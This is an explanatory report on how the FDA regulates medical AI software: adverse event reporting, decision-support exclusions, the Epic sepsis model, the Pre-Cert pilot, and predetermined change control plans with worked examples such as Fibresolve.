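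The yearly rate of reports rose roughly ninefold, from eight in three years to 100 in about four years, but the rise in harm could be much smaller. Surgeons may have used the system far more often after 2021, and nobody can calculate an injury rate without the number of operations in each period. One incident can also produce several reports. The FDA warns that reports often lack detail and cannot establish blame on their own. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. It said no credible evidence connects the system or its AI to any injury.

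In one well-documented case, Acclarent recalled a version of the software in September 2023 because it displayed the tip of a curette, a scraping instrument, in the wrong place. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) lists leaking spinal fluid and damage to the base of the skull among the possible consequences. The recall covered 141 units, and the remedy was a new version of the software. FDA attributed the fault to a change in software design and did not mention AI. Acclarent had said that the AI identified parts of the anatomy and calculated the shortest path between two points, so different code may well have displayed the instruments.

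The reports therefore justify an investigation, and the recall shows that a software change introduced a dangerous error in at least one version. Neither shows that AI injured anyone. Comparing injury rates in similar operations with and without the AI feature would provide much better evidence.

The same difficulty affects other AI devices. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports about them from 2021 to October 2025, of which at least 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. In 16 reports, Medtronic heart monitors allegedly missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one event. The maker usually has the best data on what happened, but it also has an interest in finding that its device worked.

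The FDA needs its own experts to check such conclusions, and it now has fewer of them. Current and former agency scientists told Reuters that a key unit for assessing medical AI lost about 15 of its 40 AI scientists in early 2025. Two former employees said some reviewers' workloads had nearly doubled. The health department replied that the FDA applies the same standards to AI as to any other product and is still recruiting.

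### What the 2016 law excludes

Much medical software never reaches those reviewers. In 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act removed five kinds of software function from the legal definition of a device. They are hospital administration, general wellness, electronic patient records, the storage and display of medical data, and some clinical decision support, which gives health professionals recommendations about individual patients. Decision support falls outside the definition only if it meets all four conditions in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

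1. It does not analyze a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a laboratory instrument or a monitor.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, a single test result or a treatment guideline.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

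IDx-DR fails the first condition because it analyzes photographs. A program that lists approved asthma drugs after reading a patient's record can meet all four. Its developer may then sell it without submitting anything to the FDA.

The fourth condition depends heavily on what the developer tells doctors. One of the FDA's examples is a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. It counts as a device because doctors cannot see which information it used, whether the training cases resemble their own patients, or what led to a recommendation. With better documentation, the same program might need no review. This rewards developers for being open, but it leaves doctors to check the program, with less time and data than a regulator has.

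### The Epic sepsis model

Epic's sepsis model shows what can go wrong when software spreads without review. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, built the model into its record system, where it regularly recalculated each patient's risk. Many hospitals adopted it even though the FDA had not authorized it.

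Wong, Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan independently tested Epic's sepsis model in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). They used records of 38,455 hospital stays, and patients developed sepsis in about 7 percent of them. Epic had reported that the model would rank a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it 76 to 83 percent of the time. The Michigan team found that it did so 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. At the alert threshold they studied, the model caught a third of the patients with sepsis. It produced alerts in 18 percent of all stays, and only 12 percent of those alerts were for patients who had sepsis. A lower threshold would have caught more cases but produced even more false alarms.

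Epic later overhauled the model. The health news outlet STAT reported in October 2022 that the company had changed its definition of sepsis and now advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. The FDA had tightened its policy a few days earlier. Under its September 2022 guidance, the exclusion did not cover software for time-critical decisions, according to the law firm Akin Gump's analysis, *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance*. TechTarget reported that the agency now listed sepsis prediction among the tools it should regulate as devices. Another law firm, Arnold & Porter (2022), suggested that concern about the accuracy of decision support in health record systems may have prompted part of the change.

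### The 2026 guidance

In January 2026 the FDA loosened the policy again. It had treated software that gives a single recommendation as a device, on the grounds that it directs the doctor. It now says it will not enforce the device rules when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This can cover, for example, a program that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. But if the program predicts trouble within the next 24 hours, the FDA still expects the maker to follow the device rules, because the doctor has too little time to examine the reasoning. Sepsis alarms also remain devices.

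Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes this as a softer stance within the same approach. FDA changed the policy without asking for public comment, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for revisions of this size. In FDA's March briefing, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said that a product built on a language model may meet the fourth condition if doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations.

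The argument for the change is that a program should not have to add inferior options to its answer to avoid regulation. But a list encourages a doctor to compare alternatives, and under the new policy the developer is the first to judge that only one answer is appropriate. In the same guidance, the FDA warns of automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. It says urgency makes this bias worse, which is a good reason to regulate alarms more strictly. However, doctors with plenty of time can also defer to a confident answer.

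The boundary can also make software less useful. The Reason Foundation, a think tank, says in its *Comments to the Department of Health and Human Services* that developers remove useful features, such as urgent alerts and exact probabilities, to keep their products outside the device rules. It argues that doctors then get weaker tools than the technology allows. If so, a rule meant to put the riskiest functions under review may lead some developers to drop them instead.

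On the same day, the FDA relaxed its policy on wellness products. The policy now covers some products that use non-invasive sensors to estimate bodily measurements, according to Jones Day's *A Relaxing 2026* (2026). National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) gives blood glucose as an example of a measurement the FDA will not focus on overseeing. The maker has to sell such a product for wellness, but a buyer with diabetes may still act on the reading.

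### Models that hospitals build, and two proposals

Some hospitals build models that they use only on their own patients and do not sell. Hospitals have generally put these models into use without FDA review. The hospital is often the only institution that checks these models and any purchased software that falls outside the device rules.

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI have published guidance for this work. They recommend a committee to oversee AI, tests on local patients before use, and continuous monitoring afterwards, as OR Manager (2025) reports. According to *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), 61 percent of hospitals using AI had tested its accuracy locally, but only 44 percent had checked it for bias with their own data. Nearly two-thirds of American hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and small hospitals are more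 likely to trust the vendor's assurances.

In 2026, Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, argued that Congress should write a separate framework for models that academic medical centers develop and use, rather than regulate them as commercial devices or leave them unregulated. Three experts supported the plan in RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. The choice of academic centers makes sense because they have the staff to test a model and the records to find out what later happened to the patients it was used on. They can measure a loss of accuracy that the FDA's reporting system would miss. The plan would do less for a small hospital that buys its software.

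In *AI and Health Care*, the libertarian Cato Institute proposes lighter oversight of commercial products, especially general-purpose chatbots. It puts the cost of a basic software 510(k) at a few hundred thousand dollars, and that of a class III device with clinical trials at tens of millions. It also says that review can take up to a year, while new models appear every few months. The median review time for AI devices on the 510(k) route is much shorter, at 134 days.

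Cato's better argument is about intended use, on which the FDA's authority depends. Millions of people already ask chatbots about their health, but a developer that improves its chatbot's medical answers risks legally turning it into a medical device. Cato proposes that the FDA not enforce the device rules if developers disclose more about their products, send regular updates on performance, and report adverse events. It also wants formal rules, because a later administration could reverse a policy that exists only in guidance.

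The adverse event reports would have the weaknesses seen with TruDi, and probably worse ones, since a person at home is less likely than a surgeon to realize that the software was wrong. The performance updates could be more useful if the FDA chose the tests and could withdraw the exemption after poor results. Otherwise, the agency would rely on figures like those Epic gave for its sepsis model. Hospitals learned how much those figures differed from the results in Michigan because one academic center chose to check and published its findings.

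## The FDA's Pre-Cert pilot: certifying the company instead of the product

All the routes to market described so far examine one version of one product. In July 2017, the FDA began piloting a different approach for software, called precertification, or Pre-Cert. The agency would first assess how well a company developed and maintained its programs, and then ask for little or no evidence about each program before sale. It chose nine companies to take part, including Apple, Fitbit and Johnson & Johnson, according to Healthcare Dive. The pilot ended in September 2022, and the FDA never adopted the program.

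Certifying the company has a sound basis. Much of an application for a software device describes how the company writes, tests and repairs its code. These practices may be much the same for all its products, so the FDA could check them once instead of with every application. And since next month's version doesn't exist yet, a regulator today can examine only the company that will make it.

### How precertification would have worked

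*Software Precertification Program* (2019), the FDA's working model, sets out the design. The process begins with an "excellence appraisal" of two to five days. The company chooses which of its business units to submit. FDA staff then interview the unit's engineers and clinicians, follow some of its products through development, and judge the unit on product quality, patient safety, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and a "proactive culture" of looking for problems.

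Because companies work in different ways, each would also propose its own performance indicators and send the FDA regular summaries, which the agency did not intend to publish. One sample indicator was the number of old bugs that return after an update, a reasonable sign of whether a company controls its changes. Another was the ratio of positive to negative sentiment about a new feature, which measures popularity more than safety.

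A company that qualified would receive one of two levels of certification. Level 1 was for companies with good processes but a limited record, including some that had never sold a medical device. Level 2 required a proven record.

The next step was to decide whether a given product needed review. This depended on the company's level and on the product's category in the international risk matrix, in which IV is the highest:

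| Category | New product | Major change | Minor change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IV | Streamlined review | Streamlined review | No review |
| III | Streamlined review | Level 1: streamlined review; level 2: no review | No review |
| II | Level 1: streamlined review; level 2: no review | No review | No review |
| I | No review | No review | No review |

Under Pre-Cert, IDx-DR, which fits category III best, would have needed a streamlined review before its first sale. A maker with level 2 certification could then have released even a major change to it without review. The special controls that actually apply to IDx-DR require a new 510(k) for such a change.

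A streamlined review would leave out the documents on how the company develops software, since the appraisal had already covered them. Reviewers would still see the evidence specific to the product, such as clinical data, algorithm tests, a hazard analysis and the label. They might watch a demonstration or go through test logs by screen sharing. The FDA expected this to save time, but thought that the amount and complexity of the clinical data would determine how long a review took.

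Finally, the company would monitor each product in use under a plan submitted to the FDA. In one of the working model's examples, a program that helps radiologists detect disease records both its own answer and the radiologist's final reading. When radiologists start to reject more of its findings, the maker investigates, discovers a defect and issues an update. In another, a maker traces a rise in complaints to a change in another company's wearable sensor, and the FDA warns other makers whose software relies on the same sensor.

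This may have been the most valuable part of the design, because adverse event reports rarely reveal a gradual loss of accuracy. But the agency planned to look at trends and summaries, not raw data. The radiology example works only because a doctor reads every image. Nobody checks most of IDx-DR's negative results, so its maker would have to arrange separate eye exams to learn how often they were wrong.

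### What the tests found

The FDA issued a test plan along with the working model, under the same title, *Software Precertification Program* (2019). The main question was whether an appraisal and a streamlined review together gave as good a basis for a decision as an ordinary review.

For the first test, FDA staff took software submissions that the agency had already reviewed and kept only the parts that a streamlined review would include. They replaced the rest with a mock appraisal summary based on public comments and visits to the pilot companies. Reviewers with software experience then considered whether they could reach a decision, and FDA (2019) reported in a mid-year update that they generally could.

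The final report, FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), is less encouraging. It concludes that an appraisal summary should be either a short statement that the company is precertified, which reviewers accept without further review, or a detailed report that they study in depth. Medium-length summaries raised more questions than they answered, particularly for reviewers who had no first-hand knowledge of the appraisals. However, a short statement requires reviewers to trust a judgment they cannot check, and Lenz (2022), in *FDA's Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?*, points out that a detailed report may be as much work for the company as the documents it replaces.

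This was also a fairly easy test. The mid-year update does not give the number of submissions or how often the mock decisions matched the original ones. It also does not mention any rejected products, which could have shown whether reviewers would still notice a bad product with fewer documents.

In the second test, which ran alongside new applications, a company went through an appraisal and then filed an ordinary application. One team of reviewers received only a streamlined package and could request specific documents from the full application if they found gaps. The official decision rested on the full application, so the experiment could not put an unsafe product on the market. The FDA had planned to include 510(k) submissions, but the final report describes a comparison with De Novo reviews.

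The results were inconclusive. The FDA's *Developing the Software Precertification Program* (2020) notes that the extra documents reviewers needed to reach a comparable outcome varied from case to case. Two years later, the agency said basing the test on De Novo submissions had not been the best method. It did not report how often the two kinds of review agreed.

The appraisals went better. Each took three or four days and a team of at least five FDA specialists, and they could be done remotely during the COVID-19 pandemic. The FDA learned more from data on whether a company's processes were working than from the written procedures alone. However, it had not fixed its criteria before the first appraisals, and the results were too vague to support regulatory decisions. It also found more than 250 overlapping measures in use, covering things like complaints, defects and failed updates. Many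 concerned reliability or users' experience, which don't necessarily show whether an app improves anyone's health, and measures of patient benefit were harder to find.

A deeper weakness was that the test plan could not properly check precertification's assumption that companies with excellent processes make excellent products. The plan said that a high correlation between the two would support the approach, but to measure it, the FDA would have needed companies that did badly in the appraisal as well as companies that did well, with several products from each. The plan instead treated the model as confirmed once it stopped changing over multiple submissions, which could also happen if the test was not hard enough to expose the model's faults.

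### Obstacles in the law

Critics disputed the FDA's legal authority for the pilot from early on. In October 2018, Senators Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith wrote to the agency about it. Citeline's opinion piece *Digital Health Precertification* says that the senators chided the FDA for exceeding its powers, and that the agency responded by tying the pilot to De Novo classification, which diluted the pilot's impact. McCarty (2019), in *FDA falls back to de novo path for software pre-cert*, also describes the move as a response to critics who called the proposal extralegal.

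De Novo was attractive because the special controls for a new type of device could include parts of the appraisal or a duty to collect data after sale. FDA's *Software Precertification Program* (2019), a third document with that title, explains how the agency hoped to use De Novo to run the pilot without a new law. The pilot's final report describes what went wrong.

The pilot was too small to represent the industry. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency needs approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget before it asks ten or more people or companies the same questions, so the FDA enrolled nine companies. A few others volunteered for the later tests, but there were still too few.

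Relying on De Novo left the FDA with few products to test, since nine companies do not produce many new types of device in a few years. Even across the industry, De Novo decisions on AI devices are rare.

Special controls were another problem because they apply to a whole type of device. Suppose the FDA had authorized a participant's sleep-monitoring app on the condition that its maker submit performance data every quarter. Any competitor that later claimed equivalence to the app would have had to do the same, even if it had never joined the pilot. The FDA had intended some controls to apply only to companies seeking certification, but concluded that it could not limit the scope of the resulting classifications.

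The FDA also could not make participants provide more information than existing law required. Participants volunteered a good deal, but they measured different things in different ways, and the agency struggled to turn the results into a repeatable method. Because the companies chose to take part, the pilot offers little evidence of how a less cooperative company would behave under a compulsory system.

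The FDA concluded that its model was "not practical to implement under our current statutory and regulatory authorities" and that a new approach would need legislation, which could supplement the existing routes. The agency had warned in its 2019 working model that the full program might require new authority. Bakul Patel, who had led the FDA's digital health work, told RAPS as he left the agency that he had always known the program would need it. Lenz notes that in its final report the FDA nevertheless gives no details of the law it calls for.

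The paperwork law spares companies needless forms, and common special controls hold competing products to the same requirements. But together, these legal limits make it hard for a regulator to test a new rule on a small scale. Congress then has to decide whether to authorize the rule when there is no good evidence that it works.

### Can a good company vouch for its products?

Legal limits were only part of the problem. The FDA also found that appraisals could not replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. It was not even ready to say which low-risk devices could be sold based on an appraisal alone. Yet the working model would have let a level 2 company sell new category II products without review. New legislation could make that legal, but the FDA would still lack evidence that an appraisal could replace the review.

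These findings support the main objection to precertification, that a good company can make a bad product. When the three senators wrote again in October 2019, they still doubted that the planned system could adequately protect the public (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Senators Warren, Murray, and Smith Raise Further Questions About the FDA’s Oversight*, 2019).

A large company can have excellent software teams and still release a dangerous update. For example, Johnson & Johnson, one of the nine participants, owned Acclarent at the time of the TruDi software recall in 2023. The recall was not a failure of Pre-Cert, which never certified TruDi and would have appraised a single business unit, not necessarily the whole corporation.

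The objection is stronger for AI, because careful engineering does not guarantee that a model will recognize disease in a new group of patients. Epic was an experienced software supplier, yet its sepsis model performed well below the company's own figures. An appraisal of Epic's coding practices might well have missed this shortfall, which tests on patients at other hospitals would have been more likely to reveal.

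The FDA replied that it would combine company appraisals with oversight of individual products. In the working model, precertified companies had to meet the same legal standard of safety and effectiveness as everyone else, riskier products still went through review, and every new product that used the pathway would be monitored. Recurring problems or a merger that affected the company's processes could trigger a new appraisal.

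Monitoring products after release works well for faults that show up quickly in routine data and that a company can fix with an update. It works less well for a diagnostic program that misses disease, because routine data may not reveal the error. The pilot had difficulty finding measures of health benefit, which suggests that this problem was practical as well as theoretical.

Company-level regulation still has advantages. Gottlieb, who was FDA commissioner during the pilot's early years, favors what he calls a "firm-based approach". In an article reposted by WWSG, a speakers' agency, he argues that companies have a reason to improve their testing and monitoring if this earns them lighter review before sale. But this reward can distort competition. Citeline's *One Small Step For US FDA, But Maybe A Giant Leap* cites a critic who thought the FDA had not settled whether the program would give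 certain companies an unfair advantage.

The final report suggests a more modest plan. The FDA would appraise companies that make devices of any risk level, and its remaining product reviews would concentrate on clinical performance, cybersecurity and whatever else an appraisal cannot reveal. This is more convincing than the original plan. There is little point in checking for each product whether a company tracks its versions and fixes bugs promptly, since an appraisal can establish that, but not whether a particular program gives patients the right diagnosis.

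### What Congress has done since

Congress does not appear to have passed the broader law that the FDA asked for. As of July 2026, the FDA's *Digital Health Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* page still said that a new approach would require a legislative change. Gottlieb's *Congress must adopt a more modern policy scheme for advancing medical AI* (2024) urged lawmakers to borrow from the VALID Act, an earlier bill on diagnostic tests. Witnesses made similar requests at a House hearing in September 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Lawmakers Urged to Update FDA Authorities to Keep Up With AI* (2025), an executive of the medical AI company Viz.ai expressed sympathy for the FDA, which he said had to evaluate a technology it was not designed to evaluate.

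Congress did address a narrower problem in December 2022, three months after the pilot ended, when it gave the FDA explicit authority to approve predetermined change control plans. Like Pre-Cert, these plans spare makers some new submissions, but they cover only changes that the FDA has reviewed for a particular product.

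## Predetermined change control plans: approving updates in advance

A predetermined change control plan lists the changes a manufacturer expects to make to a device and the tests each change must pass. If the FDA authorizes the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make changes that pass without a new submission. Each update therefore depends on test results rather than on a judgment about the company, which Pre-Cert would have relied on.

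### Why not keep the model locked?

A locked model avoids the risk of a faulty update, but it can still lose accuracy as scanners, patients and diseases change. González, Fuchs and colleagues (2024) point out in *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* that a locked model, unlike a radiologist, cannot adjust to such drift.

Retraining carries its own risks. A network that trains only on new cases can get worse at older ones, a problem engineers call catastrophic forgetting. Mixing old cases back in helps, but privacy rules may have forced the maker to delete them. New data can also introduce new biases. Someone therefore has to test each new version, and the dispute is over whether the FDA must see the results before release.

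In the past, a manufacturer usually had to get approval again to update a device, at least for significant changes. González and colleagues cite a finding that only 2 percent of FDA-approved AI devices had reported an update with new data. They blame the cost and delay of getting approval again, but they note that many products were too new for their performance to have declined seriously.

### From a discussion paper to a statute

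The FDA introduced the idea on April 2, 2019, in a discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*. A maker would submit "pre-specifications", describing the changes it expected to make, and an "algorithm change protocol", describing how it would make and test them. If either document later seemed to need refining based on experience in use, the agency might conduct a "focused review" (Mulero's *FDA Proposes Regulatory Framework for AI- and Machine Learning-Driven SaMD* (2019)). The paper set no policy, and the FDA acknowledged that it might need new legal authority to implement the idea fully (Covington's *FDA Outlines Proposed Framework for Regulating Artificial Intelligence Software* (2019)).

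Congress supplied that authority on December 29, 2022, by adding section 515C to the main federal law on drugs and devices. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 360e–4*, the FDA may authorize a plan only if the device is safe and effective without the planned changes. A maker therefore cannot get an unsafe or ineffective device onto the market by promising to improve it. A device on the 510(k) route must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. The FDA may set performance requirements for the changes and require the maker to notify the agency if the device does not work as intended under the plan.

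In a webinar, FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), agency staff explained that the statutory section covers all types of devices and that plans are optional. The section mentions only premarket approval and the 510(k) route, but the FDA also accepts plans with De Novo requests under the separate law on that route.

FDA gives detailed instructions in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), guidance that it drafted in 2023 and completed in December 2024. The agency issued a newer version on August 18, 2025 (Knobbe Martens), which keeps the same three-part plan (FDA, 2025). Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the newer version also covers labeling, quality systems and the changes that still need a new submission.

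An authorized plan is legally binding on the maker, unlike guidance. A device that departs from its plan is generally "adulterated" and "misbranded" under the statute, and the FDA can seize it or ask a court to stop its sale.

### The three parts of a plan

The *description of modifications* lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the maker expects afterwards. The 2024 guidance recommends a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. The maker must also say how often it expects to update the device, whether software or a person will install the updates, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

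A plan can in principle cover a continuously learning model. The FDA says it will consider automatic updates and suggests that makers limit how far such updates can go. But AI devices on the market were still generally locked in October 2026, according to Afdideh and colleagues. For now, plans mainly help makers move from one locked version to the next.

The *modification protocol* explains how the maker will carry out each change. It first describes where new cases will come from, how experts will establish the correct diagnosis, and how the maker will keep test cases away from the people developing the model. It then specifies which parts of the model may change and what will trigger retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or signs of drift. The maker must choose its performance measures, statistical tests and pass marks in advance, much as the designers of an adaptive trial fix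 their rules before it starts. Finally, the protocol covers how the maker will release the new version, what it will tell users, and how it will monitor the version after release. If a version fails its tests and the maker cannot resolve the failure, the maker must record the result and not release the change.

The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of the planned changes. It compares the device with each change to the device with none, then considers how the changes interact and what their combined effect is. Suppose a maker plans to retrain an eye-screening program to catch more disease and to let it work with a cheaper camera. Each change might be safe alone, but the more sensitive model could raise many false alarms on the cheaper camera's blurrier images, a problem that testing each change separately would miss.

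### Which changes qualify

The guidance describes three kinds of change that may suit a plan. A maker may retrain the model on more data of the same type to improve performance. The maker may add inputs, such as images from another make of scanner or the patient's age. It may also make some changes to how the device is used, such as adapting it to a subgroup of the patients it already covers. The intended use has to stay the same.

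The FDA illustrates the limits with invented products:

| Product | Allowed under its plan | Needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for unstable patients in intensive care | Retraining to reduce false alarms while keeping sensitivity within a set margin | Claiming that it predicts instability before it begins |
| Skin lesion analysis for primary care | Running on more smartphones whose cameras meet set specifications | Using a heat-sensing camera, or selling a version to patients |
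| Ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol |
| Feeding tube check on chest X-rays | Higher sensitivity and support for more X-ray machines | Also detecting a collapsed lung |

In the intensive care example, the maker retrains its model as planned and finds that the model can now give earlier warnings. These might be more valuable than the planned improvement, but the protocol contains no method for testing predictions, so the maker has to return to the FDA before making the claim. The ventilator example is stricter still. The plan includes the change, and the new version may work well, but the maker did not test it in the agreed way. This strictness is necessary because a maker could otherwise look at its data and then choose a new reference standard that made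 the update look better.

### Fibresolve, a lung test updated under its plan

Fibresolve is an AI program that reads chest CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. Doctors have to distinguish the disease from more than 200 other lung conditions and sometimes need a surgical biopsy, which can be dangerous. The FDA authorized Fibresolve and its change control plan through De Novo classification in 2024. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) covers the first update and was written partly by staff of Fibresolve's maker, IMVARIA.

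Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second neural network, which uses the scan and the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath). The program combines the two networks' results. If any of the extra information is missing, it uses version 1 instead, as it did for 29 of the 300 patients in the test.

The plan set two kinds of pass mark. Version 2 had to meet the endpoints set for the original device, a sensitivity above 30 percent and a specificity above 80 percent. It also had to show that it was not worse than version 1 by 10 percentage points or more on either measure. The company ran both versions on the same 300 patients who had been in the main study of version 1, of whom 83 had the disease. None of them had been in the training data. The results were as follows:

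| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all 300 patients | 41.0% | 44.6% |
| Specificity, all 300 patients | 86.6% | 88.0% |
| Sensitivity, 137 patients with high-quality scans | 55.0% | 57.5% |
| Specificity, 137 patients with high-quality scans | 82.5% | 84.5% |

Version 2 passed, and across all 300 patients it found three more cases of the disease and raised three fewer false alarms. The totals imply that it was right about eight of the ten patients on whom the two versions disagreed, but ten disagreements are too few to rule out luck. The confidence interval for the change in sensitivity ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1, so the test excluded a large loss but did not establish an improvement. Among patients with well-preserved lung function, both versions found only 11.8 percent of cases, so the extra information did not help with early disease.

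The 10-point margin is generous for a test that finds fewer than half of all cases. With similar statistical uncertainty, version 2 could have found about five percentage points fewer of the cases than version 1 and still passed.

Testing both versions on the same patients' scans kept differences between patients from distorting the comparison, and it avoided a new trial, which would have been expensive for such a small change. But the company already knew how version 1 had performed on this group, and Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that the study is not an independent validation. In its guidance, the FDA asks makers who reuse test data how they will avoid learning too much about it, since a developer can gradually fit a product to a familiar test. The patients' records also date from 2005 to 2018, so they can show whether the update made the software worse, but not whether the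 software works on the scanners and patients of 2026.

### How small losses add up

Fibresolve has had one update under its plan, so its previous version and its original version are the same. After several updates they differ, and it matters a great deal which one the maker compares the new version with.

Suppose a device starts with a sensitivity of 90 percent, and its plan lets each update lose up to three points compared with the version before it. The maker releases five updates, each two points less sensitive than the last:

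| Version | Sensitivity | Loss from previous version | Loss from original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | | |
| Update 1 | 88% | 2 points | 2 points |
| Update 2 | 86% | 2 points | 4 points |
| Update 3 | 84% | 2 points | 6 points |
| Update 4 | 82% | 2 points | 8 points |
| Update 5 | 80% | 2 points | 10 points |

All five updates pass. But among 1,000 patients with the disease, the original device missed 100 and the last one misses 200.

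If the plan measures the same three-point limit from the original version, update 2 fails because it is four points worse. The maker has to keep update 1 or build something better. No later update can be more than three points below the original, unless it passes the tests by chance.

Comparing updates only with the original version also has a weakness. If an early update raised sensitivity from 90 to 95 percent, a later one could lower it to 88 percent and still be within three points of the starting level, even though patients would lose seven points of sensitivity. The 2024 guidance therefore calls for makers to test each new version against both the original and the most recent one.

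A fixed minimum score is not enough, because an update can meet it and still perform worse than an earlier version. Afdideh and colleagues showed this with an experimental program for predicting sepsis, whose first version had a sensitivity of 72.3 percent. To check their rules, they deliberately mixed data from another hospital into the training set for an update, which had a sensitivity of 70.2 percent. That was above the minimum of 66 percent but 2.1 points below the first version, and the rules allowed a loss of only 1.5, so the system sent the update to clinicians for review. A comparison with the version immediately before, which had reached 80.9 percent, would have shown a much larger fall, although specificity rose from 88.1 to 95.0 percent at the same time. Because the researchers engineered this case, it is not evidence of how often real updates get worse.

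Section 515C also limits drift from one product to another. Another maker may use as a predicate only the version that the FDA authorized before any changes under the plan, so it cannot compare its device with a version that updates have made worse. However, the original maker may later file a new 510(k) for its updated device, perhaps to make a change outside the plan, and once the FDA clears that device, it can serve as a predicate. The agency says it does not intend to re-review the adequacy of the earlier updates, although it does ask for the device's current performance. The standard of comparison can therefore decline slightly with each new clearance, unless the FDA requires makers to keep comparing with the first authorized version.

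### Few makers have used plans

Of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorized in 2024, 28 had a change control plan, according to Almarie and colleagues. American companies included plans with 17 of their 71 devices (24%), and foreign companies with 11 of their 97 (11%). Plans were less common in radiology, where 15 of 125 devices had one (12%), than in other specialties, where 13 of 43 did (30%). The count relies on public summaries, so it may miss plans that makers did not mention there.

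Almarie and colleagues suggest that manufacturers were unsure how to put plans into practice. The final guidance came out only in December 2024, so this figure is more useful as a baseline than as a measure of the policy's success. The FDA has since written plans into at least one device category, the 2026 category for radiology software that takes measurements. Interest has also spread abroad. Morgan Lewis' *Key Takeaways from the AI Trends in Medical Devices Panel* (2025) describes "burgeoning global adoption", and the European Union's AI Act has its own provision for changes specified in advance.

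Some makers may choose not to submit a plan for practical reasons. To write one, a company has to predict what it will want to change and agree on acceptance criteria before it has the new data. If it cannot settle the details with the FDA, it can withdraw the plan and still get the device authorized. A company that expects only one significant update may find an ordinary 510(k) simpler.

### Surprises, self-monitoring and the clinic

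A plan can only include what its maker thought of, and the events that make medical AI less accurate are often unexpected. A plan can still specify a procedure without predicting the cause. For example, the maker might commit to retraining the model whenever accuracy falls below a certain level. This works if new data of the same kind can solve the problem. If the device needs a new type of input or a different reference standard, the maker must go back to the FDA, just when a quick repair would be most useful. That delay seems acceptable for most devices, because surprising problems especially deserve an outside review, and the maker can stop selling or withdraw the device in the meantime.

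A more serious concern is that the maker monitors itself. It collects the data, runs the tests, decides whether the update has passed and watches for problems afterwards. The FDA does not normally see the results before release. It also cannot rely on adverse event reports to catch mistakes, because Babic and colleagues found that these reports miss a gradual loss of accuracy.

Fixed pass marks are meant to leave the maker little discretion, and breaking the plan is illegal. But the guidance leaves the pass marks to negotiation, and González and colleagues complain that regulators have not defined what counts as a deterioration. The maker may also retest a failed update if an investigation concludes that the failure had nothing to do with the plan itself. That is sensible when a server crashed during the test, but the maker conducts the investigation.

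Repeated attempts matter because any statistical test sometimes passes a bad product. Fibresolve's test had a 5 percent chance of passing a version that was exactly 10 points worse on a given measure. If a company tried five such versions, each on a fresh set of patients, the chance that at least one would pass would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. An independent laboratory that held the test cases and recorded every attempt would remove much of this problem. Publishing the results of each update, as IMVARIA did, also helps. The guidance recommends that labels summarize a device's current performance.

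Another objection is that a plan covers the device but not the clinic around it. In 2020, Gerke and colleagues called for a "system view" in regulating medical AI, in an article that the FDA's guidance lists among those discussing the 2019 paper. For example, an update could make a hospital alarm more sensitive but also cause a few more false alarms, and still pass every test in its plan. If nurses who were already overwhelmed then started to ignore the alarm, fewer patients would get help in time.

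The FDA has partly anticipated this. In its guidance, it asks makers to consider whether a stored set of cases is enough to test a change or whether people need to use the updated device, how they will tell users what is different, and whether users will be able to refuse an update. But these are not fixed requirements, and Fibresolve's update went through a comparison on stored scans without any doctors using it. For changes to an alarm or anything else that depends on a quick human response, the FDA should require a trial with users, either before it authorizes the plan or before the maker releases the update.

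### Could a plan cover a new foundation model?

The hardest case is a product built on a foundation model, a general-purpose AI model that can serve as the base for many products. González and colleagues point out that retraining one from scratch is often too demanding for a device maker. The maker is more likely to replace the whole model with a newer one, possibly from another company. The 2024 guidance does not mention foundation models, so whether a change control plan can cover that replacement depends on the guidance's general rules.

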